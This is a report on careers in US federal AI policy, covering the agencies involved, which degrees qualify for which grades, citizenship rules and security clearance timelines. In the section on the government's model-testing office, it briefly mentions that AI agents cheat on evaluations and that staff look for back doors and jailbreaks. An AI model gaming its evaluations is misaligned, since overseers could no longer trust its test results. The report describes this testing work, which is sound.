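# Credentials, clearances and career timelines in government AI policy work

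## What is government AI policy work, and who does it?

Government AI policy work is what public officials do about artificial intelligence through law, spending and regulation. Officials test advanced models, decide which chips companies may sell abroad, write bills on what developers must disclose, and set rules for how the armed forces use AI. An AI policy role is a government job that involves advising on, drafting, deciding or carrying out such rules and programmes. This report focuses mainly on the US federal government. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes it as possibly the single most important actor in how AI develops.

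Anyone considering such a career faces a timing problem. Getting a first federal job takes months, and longer if the job requires a security clearance, which is official approval to see classified information. Reaching a post with real authority takes years. Some forecasters, however, expect that within a few years there will be transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. A person's AI timelines are the probabilities they assign to when AI will reach a given level of capability. Someone with short timelines may fear spending the whole decisive period in junior jobs.

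Most of the jobs are in Congress, federal departments and agencies, or the White House. Congress writes the laws and sets a federal budget of about $6 trillion a year. Departments and agencies turn laws and presidential orders into rules, contracts, grants and tests, and they employ nearly all the staff. The White House, formally the Executive Office of the President, has only about 2,000 staff by 80,000 Hours' count, and its influence comes mostly from telling the agencies what the president wants.

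### Four jobs

A legislative assistant works for a single member of the House or Senate and follows several subjects at once, perhaps AI alongside energy or banking. The assistant receives letters from constituents and companies, requests to co-sponsor bills, and background papers. Before a January 2026 hearing on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, for example, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) issued a charter that covered the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and a House task force report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The assistant condenses such material into a page or two and some questions for the member to ask. Assistants also work with Congress's drafting lawyers to turn a member's idea into legal text. One amendment from June 2026, on file with the House Rules Committee (2026), would require the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to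 set up a cell of analysts to track the progress of China and other adversaries towards artificial general intelligence. Members file such texts under their own names, without the assistant's name on them.

In an agency, the work often starts with a document that the president has signed. On 2 June 2026, for example, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, lists the resulting tasks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, and several White House offices had 30 days to issue binding directives on the security of civilian federal systems. The Treasury had the same 30 days to lead the creation of a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities. For a GS-13 analyst at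 CISA, an experienced specialist on the civil service scale that runs from GS-1 to GS-15, a task of this sort means writing a first draft, handling comments from other agencies, meeting with the lawyers and writing a memo of options for the boss. The draft then goes up through an office director and the agency's leadership, and the directive is issued under the authority of the Secretary of Homeland Security.

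Orders of this kind leave staff to work out many of the details. Trump's order set up early government review of "covered frontier models" but did not define the term, and gave officials 60 days to do so.

A technical evaluator at CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI models, spends more of the day working with code. Some developers provide their models under voluntary agreements, and the evaluator downloads others that developers have published. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office's page under its newest name, lists demonstrable risks such as cyberattack, biological threats and chemical weapons as testing priorities. Staff also look for back doors in systems from adversary countries. After the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026, the office tested it and published an assessment.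 Staff also check the tests themselves, and the office's research blog has discussed AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

The assessment carries the office's name, and the office's leaders are responsible for it. They cannot block a release because of a bad result, since the agreements are voluntary. Developers still take part. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that reviews run within the Commerce Department had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

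White House advisers handle a lot of work that starts elsewhere in government. They draft documents, chair meetings, settle disputes between departments and give the president papers to sign. In January 2025, after revoking Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Trump told three of his advisers to review every policy, regulation and directive that agencies had issued under it and identify any that stood in the way of his new policy (Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduces the text). Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. The hours are bad, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours, wrote that the "pace and character of your workday can change at a moment's notice".

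### Employment systems and ranks

None of these four people normally signs the final document. Who may sign depends on a person's rank and on which of three separate systems they came to the job through.

The career civil service is by far the largest group. Its members are nonpartisan, stay on when a new president takes office, and after a probationary period normally have legal protection against dismissal without cause. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, writes most of the hiring rules. Under those rules, an agency fills a job in the *competitive service* by advertising it, assessing applicants against set criteria and choosing from the best qualified. Jobs in the *excepted service* fall outside those procedures. For example, agencies can hire lawyers under an authority called Schedule A, and the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA)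 have their own hiring systems. Many excepted jobs are ordinary permanent careers, though some newcomers take "excepted" to mean temporary or political.

Most white-collar career staff have a grade on the General Schedule (GS), which sets pay and rank. It has fifteen grades, each with ten pay steps. An analyst at GS-13 usually works without close supervision and often manages nobody. At GS-14, people commonly lead a team or act as the senior expert on a subject, and at GS-15 many run a division. Titles vary so much between agencies that the grade is often the better guide to seniority. Some agencies, including the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), have replaced the grades with broader pay bands. CAISI is part of NIST, so a CAISI evaluator may have no GS grade.

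The Senior Executive Service (SES), the corps of top managers that Congress created in 1978, ranks above GS-15. Its members run large offices and connect the political leadership with everyone below. Most are career officials. Political appointees may hold at most a tenth of SES posts across the government.

Political appointees form the second system. The administration chooses them, and they normally leave by the time it ends, often sooner. The roughly 4,000 posts range from cabinet secretaries, who need Senate confirmation, to confidential assistants in their twenties, whose jobs are technically in the excepted service. Appointees hold most of the positions with the legal power to issue a rule or approve a policy. A White House AI adviser may be an appointee or a career official on loan from an agency. 80,000 Hours notes that both kinds of White House staff have to advance the administration's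 policies, whether or not they agree with them.

Congressional staff work under neither of these systems. Each member and committee hires its own staff, sets their pay within a budget and can dismiss them at will. A typical ladder in a member's office goes from staff assistant to legislative correspondent, legislative assistant, legislative director and then chief of staff. OPM plays no part, and GS grades don't apply, although they matter a great deal for staff who later move to an agency.

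### The bodies that matter for AI

No single department is in charge of AI. Responsibility has gone to whichever parts of government happened to have a relevant power already. The people who control chip exports and the people who test models both answer to the Secretary of Commerce, while an intelligence agency is responsible for the government's classified testing.

| Body | Where it sits | Main work on AI |
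|---|---|---|
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | White House | Advises the president and coordinates technology policy |
| National Security Council | White House | Coordinates military, intelligence and foreign policy |
| Office of Management and Budget | White House | Prepares the president's budget and guides agencies' use of AI |
| CAISI | Commerce Department, within NIST | Unclassified tests of advanced models |
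| Bureau of Industry and Security | Commerce Department | Export controls, including those on AI chips |
| National Security Agency | Defense Department | Leads classified benchmarking of models' cyber abilities |
| CISA | Department of Homeland Security | Security of civilian networks and critical infrastructure |
| Federal Trade Commission | Separate commission | Action against deceptive claims and anticompetitive conduct |
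| Congress | Legislative branch | Laws, money and oversight of everyone above |

Congress sometimes adds to the list. Its defence act for fiscal year 2026 provided for an AI Futures Steering Committee at the Pentagon. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* reproduces the provision, which requires the deputy secretary of defense to report the committee's findings by 31 January 2027. The committee's legal authority expires at the end of that year.

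Names also change. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and executive agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. NIST revised its general AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though NIST gives no date for the change and headlines on the centre's page still use the old acronym. This is the office's third name since the Biden administration announced it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its current duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which has little to do with testing.

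### The Super Intelligence Force

The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on 4 October 2026 to coordinate the federal effort on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The director of national intelligence chairs it. Its other members include the vice president and the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Its main task is to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI that also determines what the federal government is responsible for.

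The Force's 120 days began on 15 October, when it adopted its charter at its first official meeting, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, so they end around 12 February 2027. At that meeting, the members commissioned a study from the president's outside council of science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

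*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a practical division of labour, with no discussion of new laws or rules. One group looks after the accord, a set of voluntary safety pledges that AI chief executives signed at the White House in September. A Pentagon under-secretary is building a system through which developers would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards).

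By December, the Force had got SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. These commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

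It is hard to say whether the Force will leave anything permanent behind. Curi describes a divided administration in which Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have encouraged some oversight, while others fear it would slow the companies down. Scott Kupor, the OPM director and a vice chair of the Force, told her that one outcome may be to divide AI regulation among federal agencies. If so, most of the lasting jobs would be in those agencies, under the ordinary hiring rules. The Force itself draws mainly on people who already hold high office. Someone who applied for an agency job on the day Trump announced the Force could well still be waiting for a start date when its report is due.

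## Which degrees help, and how much?

For most federal policy jobs, agencies may not require a degree. Under *5 U.S.C. § 3308* (FindLaw), OPM can set a minimum educational requirement in the competitive service only if it decides that nobody without that education could do a particular scientific, technical or professional job. It must also make its reasons public. Even so, policy-career advisers often tell newcomers that the most influential government jobs go disproportionately to people with graduate degrees.

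How much a degree helps depends on the job. Some posts require one. In many others, it can replace work experience, but only up to a certain grade. In any job, it may make an applicant look better to the person hiring.

### Jobs that require a degree

The need for a particular degree is clearest for lawyers. OPM's *Qualification Standards Operating Manual* (1994) explains that the law prohibits OPM from examining candidates for attorney posts or setting their qualifications, so each agency sets its own. In practice, agencies ask for a law degree and state bar membership. A lawyer in such a post might draft export rules for AI chips at the Commerce Department or work on deceptive claims about AI at the Federal Trade Commission. Someone without a law degree can work on the same rules as a policy analyst, but can't take the attorney's job.

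For non-legal jobs, the degree requirement depends on the job's *series*, the numbered occupational category that an agency assigns to it. OPM's *Positive Education Occupational Series* lists the categories that require a degree or set coursework, including community planning and social science. Economist and engineer jobs also require one or the other. An economist needs a degree in economics, or equivalent courses plus experience or further study, and either way must have at least 21 semester hours of economics (a bachelor's degree is usually about 120 hours).

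Most policy generalists work in job series that don't require a degree. Analysts and programme staff are often in series 0301, a catch-all for administrative work, or 0343, management and program analysis. *Data Analyst 0301*, a page from the federal energy regulator FERC, states, "There is no degree requirement for this series." The intelligence series follows the same general standard, and CAISI hires its evaluators as IT specialists, in series 2210.

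### When a degree replaces experience

In these administrative series, an applicant can qualify for the lower grades through education, experience or a mixture. OPM's *General Schedule Qualification Standards* gives the minimums:

| Grade | Education that is enough alone | Experience that is enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| GS-5 | Bachelor's degree | Three years of responsible work, one of them at GS-4 level |
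| GS-7 | One year of graduate study, or a bachelor's with "superior academic achievement" | One year at GS-5 level |
| GS-9 | Master's, two years of graduate study, or a related law degree | One year at GS-7 level |
| GS-11 | Doctorate, three years of graduate study, or a related LLM (a further law degree) | One year at GS-9 level |
| GS-12 and above | None | One year at the next lower grade's level |

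Qualifying experience can come from outside government if the work was at the right level. A 3.0 grade average is one way to show superior academic achievement, so many new graduates can start at GS-7. The rules are more generous for research posts in the professional and scientific series, where a master's degree can qualify someone for GS-11 and a doctorate for GS-12.

Applicants can combine experience and graduate education to qualify for a GS-9 job, but only the education beyond what GS-7 requires counts. OPM gives the example of a candidate for a management analyst job who has six months of experience at GS-7 level and one year of graduate study. The six months meet half the requirement, but the year of study doesn't exceed what GS-7 requires, so the candidate does not qualify. Someone who leaves a two-year master's halfway through to take a job could easily assume that the year counts.

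On these rules alone, graduate school does not get anyone up the scale faster. If one graduate starts work at GS-7 while a classmate begins a two-year master's, after two years the worker could qualify for GS-11 and the classmate for GS-9. If the worker had started at GS-5, both could qualify for GS-9. A law student needs three years to qualify for GS-9 in a policy series, and in that time a worker who started at GS-5 could qualify for GS-11. A doctorate that takes five or six years leaves the student even further behind.

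But the worker has to find an entry-level job with promotion prospects, and then a manager willing to promote them every year. 80,000 Hours' guide *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) generally advises against entry-level jobs in the executive branch because people find it so hard to move up from them. It recommends getting a law degree or a relevant master's to start with more seniority. If the guide is right about the lower grades, the degree helps by letting people skip them. For someone who already has a GS-9 job with a clear path to GS-12, the table offers no reason to leave for a master's.

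### Law, policy and technical degrees compared

The figures below are approximate list prices from the mid-2020s, before scholarships. The lost earnings are for a student who would otherwise make $60,000 a year, slightly more than a GS-7's starting pay in Washington, and who has no summer income. An experienced software engineer would give up several times as much.

| Degree | Full-time length | Tuition | Earnings given up | Jobs it opens | Jobs it leaves closed |
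|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law degree (JD) | 3 years | Up to about $250,000 at leading private schools | $180,000 | Attorney posts; GS-9 policy jobs where law is relevant | Engineering, science and economist posts |
| Policy master's | Usually 2 years | $80,000 to $130,000 at private universities in Washington | $120,000 | GS-9 policy jobs | Attorney, engineering and most science posts |
| Technical master's | 1 to 2 years | Under $10,000 online, up to about $90,000 in person | $60,000 to $120,000 | GS-9 policy jobs; technical posts in the matching field | Attorney posts |
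| Technical doctorate | 5 to 6 years | Usually waived | $100,000 to $120,000, after a $40,000 yearly stipend | GS-11 policy jobs; GS-12 research posts | Attorney posts |

A law degree has the highest fees of these degrees and is the only one with an occupation reserved for its holders. It is also useful in jobs that don't require it, because much policy work consists of deciding what a text permits. But the first year of law school is mostly about litigation, which is of limited use to someone who wants to write legislation. Since July 2026, new students can borrow no more than $50,000 a year in federal loans for law school, and $20,500 for most master's degrees. A master's student in policy who pays $60,000 a year in tuition has to find almost $40,000 elsewhere, plus rent.

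The value of a policy master's lies in the internships, the writing practice and the professors who used to work in government, so it depends heavily on the school. No job is reserved for people with the degree, and graduates lost their most direct route into the agencies in February 2025, when Trump ordered an end to the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had recruited recent graduate degree holders since the 1970s.

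Few policy staff have technical degrees, so having one helps a candidate stand out. According to 80,000 Hours, senior people in government said they struggled to find qualified AI staff. The organisation thought most of that demand was for engineers and other specialists, though agencies seemed to want policy staff with technical knowledge as well. A doctorate helps most with a handful of employers, such as DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and IARPA, its counterpart in intelligence, where programme managers choose and fund research. It also meets the entry requirement for some policy fellowships. For general policy work, the five or six years a doctorate takes is a long time to spend on a narrow subject that may never come up in the job. British doctorates usually take three or four years, largely because students skip the initial coursework.

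Part-time study takes longer but lets students keep a salary throughout. Georgetown's evening law programme takes four years instead of three, and a part-time policy master's often takes about three instead of two. Studying in Washington also lets students work in Congress or at a think tank during term, which may be more valuable than the classes for someone with no contacts in the city. The workload is heavy, though, and a White House job with unpredictable hours would be hard to combine with evening lectures. Agencies may repay up to $10,000 a year of an employee's federal student loans, to a maximum of $60,000, if the employee agrees to stay for at least three years.

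Government scholarships can cover full tuition, mainly for technical students. The Defense Department's SMART programme pays tuition and a stipend in science and engineering subjects, and the student owes the department a year of civilian work for each year of funding. CyberCorps, which the National Science Foundation runs for cybersecurity students, has similar terms, with most graduates working in federal agencies. Graduates who don't complete the service have to repay the money, even if nobody is hiring. The federal hiring freeze of 2025 left some CyberCorps graduates facing that debt while they searched for a qualifying post. The obligation also commits graduates to government work for several years, and SMART assigns each scholar to a defence facility.

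### What recent vacancies accept

CAISI has advertised for a Member of Technical Staff to test American and foreign models, track AI progress and brief officials. According to the notice, "Education cannot be used to qualify for this position." Applicants for the lower of two pay bands need a year of experience equivalent to GS-12, in which they showed an understanding of machine learning or software engineering, did technical AI research or built software, and contributed to a team's projects. The higher band requires a year at GS-14 level that included designing research methods or systems and leading technical teams.

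A doctorate may still help indirectly. CAISI counts both paid and unpaid experience, so thesis research could qualify even though the degree itself can't, provided the work was advanced enough. Applicants must list the months, years and hours they worked in a résumé of no more than two pages. The office is using direct-hire authority, which lets it skip the usual rating and ranking, so everyone who meets the minimum goes forward to the hiring manager. The manager may then give weight to a doctorate from a university such as Stanford.

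In December 2025 the same office advertised for an AI research scientist. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* lists the pay as $120,579 to $195,200 and describes someone who can design sound evaluations of AI systems and improve the tests themselves. Despite the title, this was an IT specialist post in the same series and pay bands. Both bands are above GS-11, and under the general rules education doesn't count above that grade, so CAISI had not made an exception for self-taught engineers. The rules for the series have since changed. Kupor (2026), in *Competency-Based Qualification Standards for the Information Technology Management Series, 2210*, told agencies to judge candidates on set skills and their level in each.

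The US Tech Force, a federal scheme that recruits AI specialists and engineers, is advertising a different kind of job at the Pentagon. OPM's *Mission Engineer*, open until 22 December 2026, describes a post that involves simulating weapons and sensors and advising senior leaders on which research to fund. The post is equivalent to GS-14, so applicants need specialised experience, but they must also meet the basic requirement for an engineering or physical science series. For engineering, OPM's standard accepts either a bachelor's degree from a suitable programme or a combination of education and experience, which the applicant can prove with a professional licence, a pass in the national Fundamentals of Engineering exam or 60 semester hours of specified courses. A skilled programmer with none of these would be ineligible for this post but could still get the job at CAISI.

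Regulatory review has a similar hurdle, since a law graduate with no economics courses could not apply for its economist jobs. OMB's *Economist*, from November 2026, covers jobs at GS-11 to GS-14 in the White House office that reviews agencies' draft regulations. It lists work on finance, tax, education and labour but not AI, though an economist reviewing the costs of an AI rule would normally be in the same job series. A new economics doctorate would normally be enough for GS-11, while GS-12 and above would require experience.

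An applicant can learn more from the series number on a job notice than from the title. At CAISI, "research scientist" was an IT post that no degree could qualify anyone for, though the title suggests a job for people with doctorates.

### Does the degree cause the promotion?

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI policy staff by degree. One informal tally from the early 2020s covered the last five people to hold each of several senior posts. Among the secretaries of state, commerce and homeland security and the directors of national intelligence, 60 to 80 per cent had a law degree as their highest qualification. Almost all the heads of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, DARPA and IARPA had doctorates in science or engineering.

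The sample is tiny, at five people per post, and it quickly became outdated. Michael Kratsios, whom the Senate confirmed as director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy in March 2025, has a bachelor's degree in politics. Howard Lutnick, who became commerce secretary a month earlier, has one in economics. Presidents choose these officials, often from business, so their degrees are weak evidence of how a career analyst gets promoted.

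The only figures for Congress are guesses. One person with experience there estimated that a law or master's degree is held by about 60 per cent of senior staff in members' offices, 80 per cent of those on committees and nearly all of those in support bodies such as the Congressional Research Service.

Advice about graduate degrees rests on the share of senior officials who have one. Even an accurate count would leave out the people who never became senior, and the advice seldom includes the share of degree holders among the people those officials started out with. Suppose 60 per cent of senior officials have a graduate degree. If 60 per cent of the people they started out with also have one, degree holders were no more likely than others to reach the top. If the figure is 30 per cent, degree holders were three and a half times as likely to do so.

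A large gap would still not prove that the degree caused it. Law and policy schools select ambitious people who write and interview well, and who would probably have risen anyway. Some officials earn a part-time master's after a promotion, sometimes at their agency's expense. Older officials have had more years to earn degrees. Lawyers in attorney posts also raise any count of degree holders, but their jobs required the degree from the start. A better test would follow similar people for ten years after a school admitted them, and compare those who enrolled with those who declined. There seems to be no such study of federal policy staff.

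Under the hiring rules, a degree qualifies a person for an attorney post and can do the same for a GS-9 or GS-11 job. At GS-13, a master's in public policy has no formal weight in an ordinary policy series, so any advantage has to come from what the holder learned, the people they met, or the impression the degree makes. Kupor, the OPM director, thinks impressions count for too much. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reports his complaint about the "sheepskin effect", in which employers treat a degree as a proxy for ability. OPM is rewriting its standards to put more weight on assessments, but a manager choosing between two good candidates will still see where each studied.

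Advisers make their strongest claims about elite law schools. 80,000 Hours reports, as received wisdom in Washington, that Yale and Harvard law graduates are more likely to become political appointees or enter the Senior Executive Service. One person told the organisation that officials who learn a colleague has a Yale law degree sometimes joke awkwardly that the colleague will be their boss one day. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it has "not collected data to support this view". The story is believable, but it fits equally well whether the school's name helps graduates advance or Yale admits people who would have reached senior positions anyway.

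Much of this advice also comes from organisations with a stake in who enters the field. 80,000 Hours advises individuals on careers and runs a job board. The Horizon Institute for Public Service publishes guides to policy careers and places its own fellows in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Both have received money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has also paid for graduate study for people planning AI policy careers. These groups know the hiring process well, and they don't always recommend more education. Several advisers warn people off doctorates and suggest working for a year or two before any graduate school. But the groups hear mostly from people who entered the field, many of them with degrees that the same funders helped to pay for, and much less from graduates who spent $100,000 on a policy master's and never got a policy job.

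## Who is eligible, and how long does a security clearance take?

People usually need U.S. citizenship before they can start a federal job. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Citizenship* rule lets agencies appoint only U.S. citizens and non-citizen nationals, most of whom come from American Samoa, to the competitive service. The rule comes from Executive Order 11935, which Gerald Ford signed in 1976, so a president could change it without a vote in Congress. OPM can make exceptions for temporary appointments and in specific cases where hiring a non-citizen would make the service more efficient.

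### Openings for non-citizens

Ford's order doesn't cover the excepted service or the Senior Executive Service. According to USAJOBS, the government's job site, agencies may hire some non-citizens there if immigration law permits the person to work and Congress's annual spending law permits the agency to pay them. The spending law bars agencies from paying most non-citizens, but the Library of Congress' *Citizenship Requirements for Federal Employment* lists several exceptions. The most relevant one covers green card holders (permanent residents) who are seeking citizenship. Refugees and people with asylum also qualify if they have formally declared that they intend to become permanent residents and then citizens.

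A green card holder on the way to citizenship could therefore take an excepted post, such as an attorney's job on export controls. The Department of Commerce's *HR Bulletin FY07 071* (2023) allows such hiring in the department, which houses both CAISI and the export control bureau, if the person meets every legal requirement. CAISI's recent evaluator posts are harder to get because even jobs filled through direct-hire authority normally stay in the competitive service, where the citizenship rule applies. Harvard Law School's *International Student Guide Public Interest Hiring for Noncitizens* warns that even for excepted posts, agencies will prefer a citizen unless the noncitizen has a skill they struggle to find.

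Non-citizens have more options outside the agencies. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says that many think tanks are open to them, and that green card holders can take some jobs in Congress, though those jobs are even harder for them to get than for citizens. Individual congressional offices may hire only citizens. The Library of Congress, whose research service briefs lawmakers on AI, may hire up to 15 non-citizens across the whole Library from a year's budget. To do so, the Librarian must attest that no citizen who applied has the special qualifications for the job.

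Many people go from a student visa to a work visa, then to a green card and citizenship, a process that can take more than ten years. Someone who arrives for a master's at 23 might be in their mid-thirties before they can apply for an ordinary civil service job.

Dual nationals count as citizens for hiring purposes, but if the job needs a security clearance, the agency will look at the second nationality. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *We Have a Very Good Reason Why We Are So Careful*, an archived recruitment page, tells applicants that dual citizenship doesn't automatically disqualify them. A second citizenship may raise questions about loyalty or preference for another country, and the agency must resolve these in the applicant's favour before granting a clearance.

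### One Top Secret application

Security clearances come at three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and only US citizens can get one. An American with a master's in machine learning who wants to analyse Chinese AI models for an intelligence agency can't get a clearance in advance to make herself more employable. The agency must first make her a conditional offer and sponsor her for a job that requires access to classified information, according to *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the research organisation RAND. Federal rules also forbid contractors to build up a reserve of cleared employees, according to Jones in *DCSA Processing Times*.

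After receiving an offer, the candidate completes a long questionnaire called Standard Form 86 (SF-86). It asks for ten years of addresses and jobs, and for details of her foreign contacts, finances, drug use and police record. The government expects her to answer in her own words, without AI tools. Officials interviewed for *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), said people typically take three to ten days to complete the form. When investigators reject an application package for missing fingerprints or an incomplete form, the agency takes an average of 12.5 days to correct it.

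An investigator then checks her answers against records, interviews her and may speak to people who know her. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, carries out about 95 per cent of federal background investigations. Some intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, can do their own. The investigator gathers information but has no say in the decision, so the interview isn't pass-or-fail.

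A different official, usually at the sponsoring agency, makes the decision, which is called adjudication. This adjudicator applies the 13 published guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, on subjects from allegiance and foreign influence to alcohol and the misuse of computers. If the adjudicator finds her eligible, she still has to sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to see the material. Automated checks of government and public records continue for as long as she holds the clearance.

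Her job probably also involves sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that could reveal sources or methods and requires a further approval to see. The agency that controls the material decides who gets access and may also require a polygraph, a medical examination or a psychological evaluation. Most agencies don't use polygraphs, but several intelligence agencies do.

These extra steps help explain the long waits in intelligence. The University of Kansas' *Intelligence Community Tips for the Hiring & Security Clearance Process* gives an average of 9 to 15 months from conditional offer to first day. The Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office (DHS I&A) is quicker. Its *Security Clearance Process* gives an average of three to four months, though some cases take a year. The office makes no final offer until the process is over, so an applicant would be unwise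 to quit her current job before then.

### Foreign contacts, drugs and debt

Very few things in a person's past lead to automatic refusal. Adjudicators consider how serious something was, how long ago it happened, how old the applicant was and what has changed since. They treat concealment as a separate problem, so lying about a minor matter can hurt an application more than the matter itself.

Adjudicators consider whether another government could use an applicant's foreign contacts to put pressure on them. A cousin in Toronto is unlikely to matter much, while a parent who works for the Chinese state would get close attention. Having relatives who aren't US citizens doesn't disqualify anyone by itself, but it can add months because investigators may have to verify the details in depth. Machine learning is an international field, and a researcher who trained alongside Chinese students and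 still writes papers with them may have many foreign contacts to list.

Whether drug use disqualifies an applicant depends mainly on how recent and frequent it was. Federal law forbids agencies to grant a clearance to a current user of illegal drugs, and the intelligence agencies warn on their recruitment page that recent or frequent use, including of marijuana, may disqualify an applicant. For past use, much depends on who is deciding. According to Harvard Law School's *Security Clearances*, the Justice Department judges each case individually, considering what the person took, when and how often, and whether they bought or sold it. Each US Attorney's office sets its own policy. The school strongly recommends honesty but acknowledges that admitting even minor use can lead to rejection.

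Debt can count against applicants when they don't pay it. A law graduate who owes $150,000 in student loans and makes every payment has little to fear, while someone with a few thousand dollars in ignored bills or unpaid tax may have to explain. Adjudicators worry that a person who neglects obligations will be careless with secrets, or that one who is desperate for money might sell them. It can help if illness or redundancy caused the missed payments, or if the applicant has kept to a repayment plan.

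The government's regular progress reports on vetting don't include a denial rate, so applicants can't look up their odds of being denied. Even a published rate would exclude people who withdrew during a long wait or whose offers the agency cancelled before a formal decision.

### Clearance times in 2026

For employees of government contractors, a first Top Secret clearance took an average of 243 days, or about eight months, in DCSA's latest figures. ClearanceJobs, a job board and news site for people with clearances, reported that initiation took 20 days, investigation 97 and adjudication (the decision itself) 126. A first Secret clearance took 197 days, with 21 for initiation, 59 for investigation and 117 for adjudication.

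Government-wide figures look much better. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 148 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, and 85 days for moderate-risk cases, which include Secret clearances. These figures cover January to March 2026 and come from the Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials who oversee vetting reform.

| What the figure measures | Cases included | Top Secret or high risk | Secret or moderate risk |
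|---|---|---|---|
| Whole process, contractor employees, 2026 | All | 243 days | 197 days |
| Whole process, government-wide, January to March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 148 days | 85 days |
| Investigation only, April to June 2026 | Fastest 90% | 67 days | 49 days |
| Investigation only, April to June 2026 | All | 82 days | 57 days |

The 243-day figure covers contractor employees, while the 148-day figure covers national security positions across the executive branch, including civilian staff and the armed forces. The two figures also use different averages. For about twenty years, the government reported the average for only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. If nine people wait 100 days and one waits 500, that method gives an average of 100 days, while the new method, which includes every case, gives 140.

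The council's investigation figures show how much this matters, because it published them both ways for the same quarter. Counting every case raised the high-risk average by about 22 per cent, from 67 days to 82. A similar increase would raise the 148 days to roughly 180, still well short of 243. So contractors probably do wait longer than others, but this is a rough estimate, and delays in adjudication may not follow the same pattern. ClearanceJobs also notes that readers can't compare the 243 days with older DCSA figures to find out how much the service has slowed.

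Older figures cover the fastest 90 per cent of cases, but they allow a comparison over time. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that in early 2025 agencies took an average of 206 days for a first Top Secret clearance, against a goal of 114. The council's average for high-risk cases rose to 220 days that summer and fell to 205 in the autumn, before the drop to 148. The last figure calls for some caution, because Jones noted in July that the council had printed 148 as a projection, and the next report gave exactly the same number as the result.

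Reports can also give different figures for the same quarter. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for January to March shows that DCSA was completing the fastest 90 per cent of Top Secret investigations in 57 days by the end of the quarter. The following report gave 90 days for high-risk investigations in that quarter. The first figure may cover only the last weeks of the quarter and the second all three months, but the later report doesn't explain the difference.

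GAO found more serious faults in the older data. It checked 42 timeliness statistics from seven agencies for April to June 2024 and found that 36 (86 per cent) were inaccurate, 14 of them by 20 per cent or more. GAO did not choose the agencies at random, so this error rate cannot be generalised to the whole government. But most of the errors had a single cause at DCSA, which affected the reported times for 95 per cent of clearances across the government. To average the fastest 90 per cent of cases, DCSA should have dropped the tenth with the longest total times and used the remaining cases for every phase. Instead, it dropped the slowest tenth of each phase separately, which made every phase look shorter. The General Services Administration's initiation phase, for example, came out at 28 days instead of the correct 36.

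DCSA corrected the method for data from October 2024 onwards, so that mistake does not affect the 2026 figures. GAO also found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had no adequate process for checking the data it collects from agencies. The older measure left out up to 15 days that applicants spent completing and correcting the form, although officials planned to include that time from fiscal year 2026. In July, GAO (2026) still listed personnel vetting among the matters that need the office's attention.

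A reasonable estimate for a first Top Secret clearance at a contractor is eight months. Federal employees may get one in about five months, unless their case is among the slowest tenth. For anyone joining an intelligence agency that uses polygraphs, a reasonable estimate is a year or more. No law sets a deadline for an individual case, and Congress repealed the old 60-day standard in 2023.

### Starting work before the clearance

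The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of workers going through vetting can start work before the final decision. They start on a *preliminary determination*, in which the agency checks the person's form, fingerprints and a few of the most informative records, then accepts some risk while the full investigation continues. In April to June 2026, preliminary determinations took an average of 24 days for high-risk posts and 11 for moderate-risk ones.

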